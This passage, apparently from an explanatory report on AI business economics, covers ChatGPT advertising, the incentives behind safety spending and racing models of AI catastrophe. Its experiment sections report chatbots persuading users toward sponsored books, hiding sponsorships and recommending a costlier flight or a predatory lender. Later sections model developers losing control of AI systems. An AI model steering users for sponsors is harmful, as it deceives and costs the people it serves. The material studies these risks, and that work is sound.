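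A billion dollars a year spread over more than a billion weekly users is less than $1 each, while a Go subscription costs $96 a year. The average includes subscribers who see no ads and people in countries that didn't have ads yet, so a free user in the United States probably brings in much more. Still, the table's figure of $2 per 100 messages may be too high for now. If ads earned only 50 cents, the developer would lose 50 cents on the extra messages and would prefer shorter conversations. The incentive to keep people talking grows as ads earn more.

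OpenAI seems to treat free messages without ads as a cost. People on the free plan can turn ads off, but they then get fewer messages a day.

ChatGPT's ads depend on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads the user has responded to before. Someone who asks about recipes may see an ad for a meal kit. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how the selection works:

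1. The ad system turns the conversation into search queries and numerical representations, and looks for ads that match.
2. A language model trained for this purpose interprets the conversation and nominates candidates.
3. Separate checks test whether each candidate is eligible, relevant and likely to engage the user. Filters apply OpenAI's policies and the advertisers' targeting and budgets.
4. An auction decides the placement and the price.
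5. A last check can block an ad that is inappropriate or arrives too late. Otherwise the ad appears below the answer, with a neutral introduction written by another model.

In ChatGPT, the models and code that choose ads are separate from those that write answers, so a slow ad system doesn't delay the answer. The ad system reads the conversation, but OpenAI says advertisers can't "shape, rank, or alter" ChatGPT's responses.

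### Anthropic's refusal and Google's position

Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think*, published in February 2026, commits the company to keeping Claude free of ads. It gives the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would explore causes such as stress or habits, while an ad-funded one would also have a reason to look for something to sell. Anthropic argues that even ads kept apart from the answers would reward longer and more frequent use, although the most useful conversation may be a short one. It also argues that companies tend to expand advertising once their revenue targets depend on it.

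ChatGPT's first year of ads gives the last argument some support. The February test covered only logged-in users, but OpenAI now also shows ads to logged-out users. In September it began testing Sponsored Agents, which let users chat with a business's agent after they click an ad (OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*). In October it announced a test of image ads that appear while ChatGPT is making a picture, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). But OpenAI still makes the same promise about its answers, and the growth of its ad business isn't evidence that it has broken that promise.

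Refusing ads costs Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI, because Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and has far fewer free users. Its subscriptions also reward return visits, because users who keep coming back are more likely to renew. Anthropic acknowledges that its choice has tradeoffs and says it would explain why if it changed course. It also wants Claude to handle purchases and bookings, as long as the user, not an advertiser, starts the process. A commission on those purchases would create much the same conflict of interest as an ad.

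Google said in January 2026 that it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app (Goldman, 2026, *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*), a much weaker commitment than Anthropic's. Google does attach a "sponsored" section to some AI-generated answers, according to AdTech Explained's *Google’s Move into AI Ads Puts the Spotlight on OpenAI’s Monetization Strategy*. It can wait to put ads in the app because it already earns most of its money from advertising elsewhere.

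### Three ways ads could affect answers

Advertising could change what the sleepless user hears in three ways:

- **Direct influence.** The assistant recommends a sponsor's mattress because the sponsor paid.
- **Choice of topics and products.** The assistant says nothing false, but it asks about the user's mattress before it asks about stress, because mattress companies buy ads and stress has no sponsor. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) studies this kind of influence with a simulated shopping agent, looking at which questions the agent asks.
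- **Pressure for more use.** The assistant never mentions a product, but its developer has trained it to keep people talking because longer conversations leave room for more ads.

Keeping ad software separate from the model mainly protects against ads directly influencing its answers. If training rewarded conversations that earned more from ads, the model could still learn to steer users toward profitable topics, even with no connection to the ad system when it wrote an answer. A developer could also still train the model using return visits as a reward.

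OpenAI's pledge not to optimize for time spent only partly addresses the pressure to increase use. Someone who opens ChatGPT ten times a day for a minute each time spends little time in it but could still see ten ads. OpenAI has set targets for daily users before, and the pledge doesn't rule them out.

The company also keeps ads away from topics such as health, mental health and politics. A long conversation about depression therefore uses computing time without earning advertising revenue, which removes one reason to prolong the conversations where dependence is most worrying. But someone who comes back for comfort may also ask about recipes, and those chats can carry ads.

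Sensitive topics are also hard to identify. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, asks how a model could reliably recognize them among billions of personal questions. An ad from WeightWatchers, one of ChatGPT's advertisers, might suit a conversation about low-calorie dinners and still reach someone with an eating disorder.

### Experiments with sponsored answers

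*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports the largest experiment on people. The researchers asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalog of 5,495, using either a search page or a chatbot. Of the books shown, the software randomly designated a fifth as sponsored. Some chatbots simply listed the sponsored books first, while others had instructions to persuade people to choose them.

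Participants then said whether they had noticed any promotion and which books it favored. The last column gives the share of the books they named that were sponsored, counting people who noticed nothing as zero.

| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Identified sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, listed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, listed first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
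| Chatbot, persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot, persuasion with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot, concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Listing sponsored books first had little effect, since people choosing at random would have picked one about 20 percent of the time. Persuasion had a large effect, which didn't differ significantly among the five models tested. Telling people about the sponsorship hardly helped, and the drop from 61.2 to 55.5 percent could be due to chance.

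The chatbots seem to have persuaded people more by making the alternatives sound worse than by praising the sponsored books. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot added caveats to the other books or described them flatly. Checking whether the praise is true wouldn't reveal this. But the researchers didn't control which tactics the chatbots used, so the link may not be causal.

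The experiment doesn't show that people ended up with worse books. Sponsorship was random, so sponsored books were as good as the rest on average, and participants did not pay for them. Between 30 and 39 percent in each group preferred their book to a $1 bonus, with no significant differences between groups. After participants learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups and 1 point in the search group. In a real market, the company that pays most for promotion may have the highest markup, and buyers would then lose more.

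*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a case where favoring the sponsor clearly hurts the user. The researchers gave 23 models a choice between two flights, one of them sponsored and almost twice as expensive. They told the models that the company earned a commission on sponsored flights and suggested favoring them, but left the decision to the models. Eighteen recommended the expensive flight more than half the time.

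The rate was 83 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50 percent for GPT-5.1, 37 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and 28 percent for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, models recommended the sponsored flight to 64 percent of users who seemed well off and 49 percent of those who seemed poor. A model that did well on one test could do badly on another. In another test, Claude 4.5 Opus failed to disclose the sponsorship 98 percent of the time. GPT-5.1 recommended a sponsored predatory lender in 71 percent of cases.

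Users who suspect bias can protect themselves by adding a short request to their prompt. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the flight test on 12 models with such requests. The most effective one cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average for ten open models, and to zero for two OpenAI models. But most people won't think to protect themselves, because they don't notice the bias. Only 22 percent of those who faced open persuasion in Salvi and colleagues' experiment noticed any. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), a study of 179 people, about half noticed no ads in a chatbot's answers even when the chatbot disclosed them, and people rated answers with undisclosed ads as more credible and helpful.

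In all these experiments the chatbot promoted products inside its answers, which OpenAI says ChatGPT doesn't do. ChatGPT's ads are more like the books listed first, which had little effect. Sponsored Agents are closer to the labeled persuasion, although users choose to click on the ad and know they are talking to a business. The experiments also show how easily a developer could start promoting products inside answers, since a few sentences of instructions were enough to make an ordinary model do it.

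### The case for ads

The best argument for ads is that they fund service for people who would not buy a subscription. Few American consumers pay for AI, and the median user values it at about $11 a month, well below a $20 plan. Suppose such a person costs $2 a month to serve and brings in $3 from ads. The user then gets $11 of value, less the annoyance of the ads, and the developer earns $1. If the developer offered only the $20 plan, neither would gain anything.

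ChatGPT was free for more than three years before it had ads, so the choice isn't usually between ads and no access. OpenAI says ads pay for higher limits and better models on the free and Go plans. These are real benefits, particularly for people who could never afford $20 a month. But advertisers pay less to reach people with little to spend, so ads raise the least money from the users who most need free access. Ads shown to better-off free users would have to cover the difference.

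In a survey of 48 people for *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), 65 percent called ads in AI answers unacceptable and 4 percent called them acceptable. OpenAI reported in March that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few users dismissed them. Both results could be right, because the survey asked about ads inside the answers and OpenAI puts its ads below them. The survey was also very small, and OpenAI was reporting on its own product after less than seven weeks of ads.

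### What outsiders can check

Anyone can see whether ChatGPT labels its ads and keeps them below the answer. Outsiders can also study which ads appear where, as in MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026). OpenAI is testing checks by two outside firms, DoubleVerify and IAS, which protect advertisers by assessing whether a conversation is suitable for their ads. These checks don't test whether advertising influences the answers.

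To test whether ads directly influence a model's answers, a researcher could ask the same questions from accounts with and without ads and count how often the model recommends an advertiser's product. If the product normally appears in 20 percent of answers and ads doubled that, about 80 questions from each kind of account would probably reveal the difference. If ads raised the figure only to 22 percent, the researcher would need about 6,500 questions from each. Across a billion users, even a small shift could be worth a lot to an advertiser.

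The comparison would also miss any influence trained into the model, because paying users may get the same slanted answers from the same model. Comparing answers from before and after a company starts advertising could also mislead. OpenAI, for example, updates its models often, and a new model may recommend different products for reasons unrelated to ads.

Outsiders can't inspect the model's full instructions, the rewards used in training or the code that separates ads from answers. They also can't see whether the people who train ChatGPT have revenue targets. Salvi and colleagues suggest independent audits of the instructions and the model's behavior, which could detect direct influence and perhaps some steering of topics. To detect pressure to increase use, auditors would also need the company's internal goals. The public learned of OpenAI's 2025 target for daily users because employees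 talked to reporters.

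## When buyers pay for safety and when they do not

A developer that hires an outside auditor, or delays a release for more testing, has to recover the cost. Customers may pay more or stay longer because the product is safer, and the developer may avoid lawsuits and fines. Preventing a harm that affects neither customers' choices nor the developer's legal costs adds nothing to its profit.

### When a safeguard pays for itself

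A developer that cares only about profit will fund a safeguard if

C < H × (b + ℓ)

where C is the cost of the safeguard, H is the harm it averts, b is the share of that harm that comes back to the developer through buyers' choices, and ℓ is the share that comes back through liability, the legal duty to pay for damage.

Suppose a safeguard costs $3 million and averts $10 million of harm. Buyers take 20 percent of the harm into account when they choose a model, and liability makes the developer pay for another 5 percent. The developer would recover only $2.5 million of the $3 million cost, so it doesn't build the safeguard, even though society would come out $7 million ahead.

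The developer would change its decision if the cost fell below $2.5 million or if liability returned more than 10 percent. But stronger liability can lower b, because a customer who expects compensation after an accident has less reason to pay to prevent one. The cost, C, also includes the profit lost from any honest customers the safeguard drives away. If that comes to $600,000, C is $3.6 million.

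The share b depends first on who gets hurt. It can be high for a check that catches mistakes in a customer's own tax return, but is close to zero for a filter against scam messages.

### Safety that buyers cannot see

Economists call something a credence good if the buyer can't judge its quality even after using it. For example, a diner can taste whether a meal is good but can't tell whether the kitchen was clean, and someone who falls ill two days later may blame the wrong restaurant.

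Much of what makes an AI model safe is hard for buyers to see, like the cleanliness of a restaurant's kitchen. A programmer soon notices code that doesn't run, but may never notice code that leaves a database open to attackers. A patient who gets slightly wrong advice about a drug has nothing to compare it with.

Suppose a safeguard costs $4 per customer and is worth $6 to each of them. Half the developers have it, but customers can't tell which, so they will pay any developer $3 extra. A developer with the safeguard loses $1 per customer on it, while one without it collects the $3 and spends nothing. Developers therefore drop the safeguard and customers stop paying extra, even though the safeguard was worth more than it cost.

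### The customer who might leave

Even a safeguard that buyers can see may not be profitable. In 1975 the economist Michael Spence analyzed a monopolist that chooses its product's quality as well as its price. The monopolist responds to the marginal customer, who is close to not buying. Customers who would buy anyway may care much more about quality, but the monopolist cannot tell how much from the price.

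Suppose a developer with some power over price serves 50 hospitals and 100 small shops. Each customer costs it $5 a month to serve. A hospital would pay $40 for the assistant and $10 more for a safeguard, while a shop would pay $20 for the assistant and $1 more for the safeguard. Adding the safeguard costs the developer $3 per customer.

| Product and price | Customers | Monthly profit |
|---|---|---|
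| No safeguard, $20 | 150 | $2,250 |
| No safeguard, $40 | 50 | $1,750 |
| Safeguard, $21 | 150 | $1,950 |
| Safeguard, $50 | 50 | $2,100 |

The developer earns the most by leaving out the safeguard, even though it costs $3 and customers value it at $4 on average. A regulator who wanted to correct this would need to know that average, which Spence describes as difficult to determine.

The developer could also sell two versions. If shops paid $20 for the basic assistant and hospitals paid $30 for one with the safeguard, the developer's profit would rise to $2,600. This works for safeguards that protect the customer, such as a second check on drug doses, but not for safeguards against misuse, because a scammer would buy the basic version.

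### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Los Angeles County had inspected restaurant kitchens for years, but diners didn't see the results. In November 1997 a television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary kitchens, and two months later the county began issuing grade cards for restaurants to put in their windows.

Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared inspection scores, sales and hospital records from before and after Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards for restaurants. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't depend on its hygiene score. Afterward, an A brought in 5 percent more revenue than a B, which would be roughly $20,000 a year for an average restaurant in the county. Inspection scores rose by about 5 percent. Hygiene improved almost as much in cities where displaying the card was optional, though owners there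 may have expected it to become compulsory.

Jin and Leslie also reported a 20 percent fall in hospitalizations for foodborne illness. Officials in many other places cited this result when debating their own grades. But Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that it doesn't hold up with more data. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit southern California before the cards appeared, so illness there was already falling. The original method also finds an "effect" in southern counties that never changed their grading.

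In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) show that the decline is large when the comparison group is central and northern California but insignificant when it is the rest of southern California. The southern comparison seems better, because those counties went through the same outbreak. After New York City introduced letter grades, its salmonella infections fell 5.3 percent a year relative to the rest of the state, according to Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018), though other changes in the city could have contributed.

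Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores, which still suggest that a simple public grade can make customers care about a quality they previously ignored, and that sellers respond. It is less clear that diners became healthier. AI developers could also raise their scores on a published safety test without making their models safer in use. Leslie similarly warned that health insurers might change their behavior to earn the best grade even if the criteria were poor (Stanford GSB (2005)).

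### Emissions tests in New York

Restaurant hygiene grades influence where people eat because diners want clean food. A driver who takes an old car for an emissions test mostly wants it to pass, because it is other people who breathe the exhaust.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 private testing stations in New York State. The state fixed the price at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations could compete by being lenient but not by charging less. A mechanic can help a car pass by erasing its stored fault codes before the test, and a satisfied driver may come back for repairs worth far more than the test fee. Drivers whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same station the next year.

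Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a station's pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points. Since only 7 percent of cars failed, that means roughly one car passed for every hundred that should have failed. Several comparisons suggest that competition for customers was the cause:

- Stations that tested only their own organization's vehicles didn't become more lenient when rivals were nearby.
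- The effect appeared in cars from model year 2000 and earlier, whose tests were easier to manipulate. It almost disappeared in newer cars, which faced a stricter rule.
- It was also close to zero for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to shop around.
- Stations in their first year responded to nearby rivals about four times as strongly as established ones.

One more rival has a small effect. Earlier studies, some of which covered an older kind of test, estimated that stations fraudulently passed 20 to 50 percent of the cars that should have failed, so competition explains only part of the cheating. Stations might also have cheated less if they could have competed on price.

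The luxury-car result contrasts with the case of the locked-in hospital that lost its check on drug doses. Customers who can easily leave a seller get better protection for themselves, but they can also push the seller to drop protections for other people.

### A developer and its competing clients

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, examines a common arrangement in which one developer sells access to its model to several competing firms. They might be travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The model has four steps:

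1. The developer decides how much to spend on safety training.
2. Each firm bargains separately with the developer over its fee.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own use.
4. The firms decide how much to sell, and prices adjust.

If a travel agency's chatbot gives wrong legal advice about a cancellation, the agency pays the penalty or suffers the damage to its reputation. The developer pays nothing directly, so it invests in safety only because firms such as the agency will pay more for a safer model.

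Each firm tops up the developer's work until total safety training reaches a target:

k + n^ρ = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

Here n is the amount of safety data the developer collects and k is the amount the firm adds. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the developer's general data suits a firm's tasks less well than the firm's own data. The target rises with b, which here measures the cost of accidents that training could prevent, and with A, the sensitivity of a firm's profit to its costs. It falls with λ, the price of the firm's data. β measures how quickly accidents become rarer as data accumulates.

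Tsoy compares the firms' choice with two benchmarks. Industry profit is the combined profit of the developer and all the firms, and market welfare adds what consumers gain from their purchases. The table shows the formulas' results for five firms with β = 1, scaled so that the level that maximizes industry profit is 100 in each row.

| Similarity of the firms' products (0 to 1) | Best for industry profit | What firms choose | Best for market welfare |
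|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100 | 131 | 145 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 191 | 176 |

The firms always invest more in safety than would maximize industry profit. A safer firm has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals, so part of its gain is their loss. The firms invest more than would maximize market welfare only when there are enough of them selling similar enough products. With two firms this never happens, and with five it happens only if the similarity exceeds about 0.59.

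Competition doesn't necessarily make products safer, because it also leaves each firm with less profit to protect. At a similarity of 0.8, going from two firms to five lowers each firm's target by about a fifth.

The developer tends to invest too little in safety training. The training helps every client, but the developer has already spent the money when it bargains over fees, and each client keeps part of the benefit. If the developer captures half the gains in each negotiation and ρ is 0.5, then under a flat subscription it collects only a quarter of the safety data that would be best on either benchmark, as long as the firms are still adding safety training of their own. With token fees, which discourage clients from using the model, it collects about an eighth in the example with a similarity of 0.8. The clients would gain as a group by paying the developer to do more, but they negotiate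 separately, so this doesn't happen.

### What regulation does in Tsoy's model

| Measure | Effect on the safety of the firms' products | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum standard for the firms' products | Rises if the standard is above the firms' own target | Firms may stop using the model |
| Minimum standard for the developer's model | Unchanged until the developer's work alone exceeds the firms' target, then rises | Developer may leave the market |
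| Larger fines for accidents | Rises | Lower profits, slower adoption |
| Subsidies for safety data | Rises if the money goes to the firms while they are adding data, or to the developer if they aren't | Public cost |

A moderate safety standard for the developer lowers the cost of safety but doesn't make the firms' products safer. The developer does the work once for everybody, and the firms cut back as it does more. To make the products safer, a regulator has to set a stricter standard for the developer or regulate the products themselves. Fines have diminishing returns. With β = 1, doubling the cost of preventable accidents raises the firms' target by only 41 percent.

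Making the developer liable may also do little to improve safety. If a regulator moves existing liability from the firms to the developer, the developer raises its fees to match and safety stays the same. New liability increases safety if training can prevent most of the accidents. Otherwise, it mainly reduces profits, and investment may fall.

Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, and in the main model none of these measures reduces total safety investment. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari had earlier found, in a model with one developer and one firm, that weak regulation could make AI less safe. Tsoy attributes the difference to that model's simpler treatment of safety costs and its lack of competition and bargaining over fees.

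The finding that firms can "overinvest" doesn't mean that AI products are too safe, because the main measure of market welfare leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers, except where firms pay for it through fines or lost reputation. Adding that harm, as an extension does, usually strengthens the case for investment if training can prevent most accidents. If much of the harm is unavoidable, adding it can weaken the case, because a safer model is cheaper to use and wider use brings more of the unavoidable harm.

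Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risk and considers only smaller errors that become rarer with more training data. The result therefore applies to errors such as a chatbot misstating a refund policy. It gives no reason to expect competing firms to pay for protection against a catastrophe.

### New developers with less to lose

A famous developer has more to lose from a scandal than an unknown one. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) shows how this can help new companies enter the market. In its model, a company labels some of its training data with the most useful answers and the rest with the safest ones. An established company under public scrutiny has to label more of its data with safe answers, which makes its model less useful, while a newcomer can concentrate on usefulness.

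The newcomer can then outperform the established company with less data, and it needs only a finite amount even if the established company has unlimited data. With values estimated for language models, within a certain range, if the established company collects ten times more data than before, the newcomer needs only 5.6 times more than before. Beyond that range, the newcomer needs hardly any more data as the established company collects more.

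The newcomer's advantage shrinks quickly if both companies face similar safety standards. When the established company has unlimited data, halving the newcomer's performance advantage from laxer standards multiplies the data it needs, at first by about 8 and later by about 15. Jagadeesan and colleagues conclude that stricter scrutiny of dominant companies encourages competition but can lead to "a race to the bottom for safety".

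They assume that all users choose the model that performs best, and that safety and performance conflict. Neither is always true, and their model doesn't show whether the newcomer would survive. But New York's emissions stations behaved similarly, with the newest responding most strongly to competition. If AI models become interchangeable, a newcomer will have fewer other ways to stand out.

### What AI customers ask for

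Business customers mostly ask about harms that would fall on them. Before a company approves a model, its security staff usually ask where the company's data will go, who can read it and whether the developer will train on it. OpenAI and Anthropic promise not to train on business customers' data by default. Since 2023, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google have also offered to cover some business customers' costs if someone sues those customers for copyright infringement over a model's output. Developers pay for these protections because customers compare them before signing.

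Consumers rarely negotiate, and Zou's survey suggests that few of them pay for privacy even when they say they value it. Egan and colleagues estimate that a developer would lose about 9 percent of its consumer demand if it raised its price by 2 percent to pay for a safeguard nobody noticed.

A bank that needs a model to draft letters has little reason to ask whether it would also help someone attack a power station. The bank might prefer a developer with a good reputation, but that gives developers a much weaker incentive to prevent such misuse than being asked about it in contract negotiations would.

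There is only weak evidence that a reputation for safety wins sales. Anthropic has presented itself as a safety-focused company from the start, and it gained many subscribers in early 2026 during calls to boycott OpenAI over its military work. But people who object to military work may not care about the safety of the model, and Anthropic had also just released a better model. On OpenRouter, customers readily move to a rival's newer model, so a developer's reputation doesn't seem to keep them for long, though hospitals and banks may behave differently.

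A better test would offer similar customers the same model at different prices, with and without an independently checked safeguard. That would separate demand for safety from demand for the coding ability of Anthropic's models.

### Refusals and lost customers

Safeguards against misuse often work by refusing requests, and they sometimes refuse honest ones. Suppose 100 of every million requests are attempts at serious misuse. A strict filter stops 90 of them but blocks about 5,000 honest requests, or one in 200. A looser filter stops 60 and blocks 500 honest requests.

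If each wrongful refusal costs the developer $2 in lost business and each successful misuse does $10,000 of harm, the looser filter saves the developer $9,000, while the 30 extra misuse cases cost other people $300,000. The developer profits from loosening the filter unless the developer bears more than 3 percent of that harm.

Developers treat refusals as a commercial problem. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 in 2024, it advertised that the models were less likely than earlier ones to refuse harmless requests. This can be an improvement, since a filter that recognizes a chemistry student's question as harmless is better for everyone. Although customers will pay for fewer mistaken refusals, few will pay for a filter that catches more criminals.

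OpenAI's "Code Orange" complaint that its safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users is harder to interpret, because that chatbot was also less agreeable. Users may have missed the old model's warmth more than they minded any refusals.

### What cheap open-weight rivals change

A closed developer can charge a premium over an open-weight rival equal to the value customers place on the difference in quality. If it adds a safeguard that customers value at 50 cents per million tokens, it can charge 50 cents more, however cheap the open model is. Tsoy similarly finds that rivals and open-weight models lower the developer's fees but don't reduce its reward for additional safety.

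That reward lasts only while the open model lacks an equivalent safeguard, and the developer still needs enough income to stay in business. Tsoy considers a newcomer that threatens to offer an equally safe model. With flat subscriptions and equal bargaining power, the existing developer then makes a profit only if it has more than two clients, because it can spread the cost of safety training among them. If clients move to an open-weight model, safety generally falls, because each has to do its own safety training instead of sharing the developer's.

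Open-weight models also reduce the harm that safeguards against misuse avert, because anyone who downloads a model can train it to stop refusing. If 60 percent of the people a closed model refuses get the same help from an open one, the $3 million safeguard averts $4 million of harm instead of $10 million. The safeguard is still worth its cost to society, but the developer's gain drops from $2.5 million to $1 million. At 80 percent, it averts only $2 million of harm and isn't worth its cost to anyone.

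Safeguards are more effective on the most capable models, because open models can't yet provide the same help. Epoch AI estimates that open models trail closed ones by six to seven months in hacking, which suggests that a closed developer's restrictions can delay the spread of a new hacking ability by about that long if other closed developers restrict it too.

### Safety spending and safety marketing

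Buyers pay for the safety they believe they are getting. Suppose the $3 million safeguard would bring in $2 million from buyers and save $500,000 in liability. A $500,000 advertising campaign about the developer's commitment to safety might bring in $1.5 million without preventing any harm. The campaign would net $1 million and the safeguard would lose $500,000, so a profit-seeking developer would run the campaign.

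Publishing test results may both attract customers and expose problems that the developer then has to fix. A useful question is whether the developer gave up something its customers or investors would have noticed, such as an earlier launch or a profitable group of users. OpenAI gave up some of GPT-4o's appeal when it withdrew the flattering update in April 2025. It later promised to let behavior problems block a launch, but it will give something up only when that promise delays a model that is otherwise ready.

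A safety rule can also have an unstated commercial motive. Z.ai's security review for companies that want to sell its flagship model covers only the large ones most able to undercut it. Smaller hosts are exempt, though they are not obviously better at preventing misuse.

Independent testing can help buyers judge safety, but only if the tester doesn't depend on the company it tests. Bennett and colleagues cite a study of bond-rating agencies, which collect fees from the companies whose bonds they rate. The study found that ratings went up when a third agency entered the market. If AI developers can choose and pay their own auditors, those auditors will have a similar reason to be lenient.

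## Competition and the risk of catastrophe

A catastrophe would hurt developers along with everyone else, so a developer has some reason to prevent one even if its customers never ask about it. But a developer that slows down to make its models safer may lose its place to a rival that doesn't. As models become more interchangeable, four things change:

- The prize for leading shrinks. If the best model earns little more than the second best, developers have less reason to race for the lead.
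- Thin margins leave less money for safety research.
- Delay costs more, because a developer with rivals close behind can lose its lead in weeks.
- A leap that no rival can match becomes more attractive. If ordinary sales earn almost nothing, AI that improves itself may look like a developer's best hope of profit.

A smaller prize should slow the race, while the other changes would mostly make it more dangerous. Nobody has measured how large these effects are, so the evidence comes mainly from mathematical models.

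### How a lead pays for safety

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled a single race to build a transformative AI system. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on their model, in which each developer has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a developer down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The chance of avoiding disaster equals the winner's safety level. The model also includes enmity, which measures how much a developer minds losing. At 0, the developer doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

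Suppose developer A leads B by 0.2, both know it, and enmity is 0.5. If A chooses safety level s, B can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − 0.2, which is then B's chance of surviving to enjoy the win. If B lets A win, B's payoff is half of s. B therefore overtakes whenever s is above 0.4. In general, the most safety A can afford without losing is

safety = lead / enmity

up to a maximum of 1. Here that is 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster.

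If B catches up until the lead is only 0.1, A's safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. But if losing also matters half as much, because the runner-up now earns nearly as much as the winner, A's safety level returns to 0.4. Since a smaller lead lowers safety and smaller losses from coming second raise it, we can't tell from convergence between models alone whether the race has become more dangerous.

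### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the race in more detail. It covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers divide their computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers, and their total computing power doubles every six months.

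The danger in Gan's model is that developers lose control of an AI system. Running a capable model adds some danger each month, and training a stronger one adds more, because nobody yet knows its properties. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both dangers. A developer that slows down therefore spends more months exposed to danger, but knows more about safety when it reaches each new level of capability.

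A catastrophe at any developer ruins all three. If they survive, each keeps a business worth B, and one of them also wins a commercial prize worth Π. Arriving early improves the odds of winning but doesn't guarantee it. A developer that arrives a year before two evenly matched rivals wins 55 percent of the time.

Gan adds up the danger over the whole period into a cumulative hazard, where 0.01 is about a 1 percent chance of catastrophe when the total is small. A racing developer accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers this hazard by at least

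N × r + κ × (N − 1) × Π / (Π + N × B)

where N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate and κ is how strongly the prize depends on arriving early. The first term exceeds r because each developer counts only its own share of the hazard its speed adds. The second comes from the chance of taking the prize from a rival. With Gan's numbers, a racing developer waits another month only if this lowers the hazard by 0.083.

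A common rule requires every developer to adopt the same research share. The developers then take the whole hazard into account, and none can gain on the others, so they would wait another month to reduce the hazard by just 0.0025.

| Situation | Computing power used for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
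| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three developers, prize doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set κ so that three racing developers would choose to spend half their computing power on research. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to produce an 18-month race, and how much difference a common rule would make, but it doesn't predict that such a race will happen. If racing carried a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, a common rule would lower that chance to about 4 percent. If the chance from racing were below about 12 percent, no value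 of κ would reproduce the assumed race.

When there are more developers, each races harder because it has more rivals to win the prize from and takes into account a smaller share of the danger. This assumes that adding a developer doesn't add danger by itself. If each developer brings its own danger, each may do less research as their number grows, but the total danger still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

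The share of the danger that comes from the contest depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. Removing it after requiring each developer to count all the hazard from its own research closes only 39 percent of the gap. The average of the two orders is 65 percent, or 44 percent in the case that starts from a 25 percent chance of catastrophe. The contest clearly matters in the model, but the 91 percent figure alone would exaggerate its importance.

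### Publishing every finding

Gan finds that if all developers published their capability findings immediately, they would slow to the pace of the common rule even without the rule. Nobody could get ahead, because a discovery by A would help B and C just as much. A would also take the full hazard of its research into account, since that research would move everyone forward.

Releases of open-weight models are very different from immediate publication. A developer can release a model's parameters while keeping its training methods secret, and can use the model privately for months first. Gan also points out that published findings would reach foreign rivals. The theoretical model leaves out deliberate misuse, which immediate publication could make easier.

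### A smaller prize or a poorer loser

The payoffs in Gan's model leave out what customers pay during the race, which is what commoditization changes. But the model can still show what happens if price competition changes the value of the prize or of the business a developer keeps if it doesn't win. The first, second and fourth rows of this table use Gan's results, and the third follows because only the ratio of the two values affects how hard developers race.

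| Extra value from winning | Value each developer keeps anyway | Computing power used for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 1 | 1 | 8% | 49% |
| 1 | 1/3 | 50% | 75% |
| 3 | 1/3 | 95% | 81% |

If price competition reduces only the payoff from winning, developers slow down considerably. If it reduces the payoffs from winning and from not winning by the same proportion, their pace doesn't change. If it mainly reduces the payoff from not winning, they race harder.

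The last row seems the most worrying description of developers' current position. Competition is already reducing their earnings from routine work, but it would not limit the profits of a company whose AI improved itself faster than anyone could copy. As Peterson's calculations showed, investors have also valued OpenAI and Anthropic at prices that make no sense if the companies end up selling tokens at cost.

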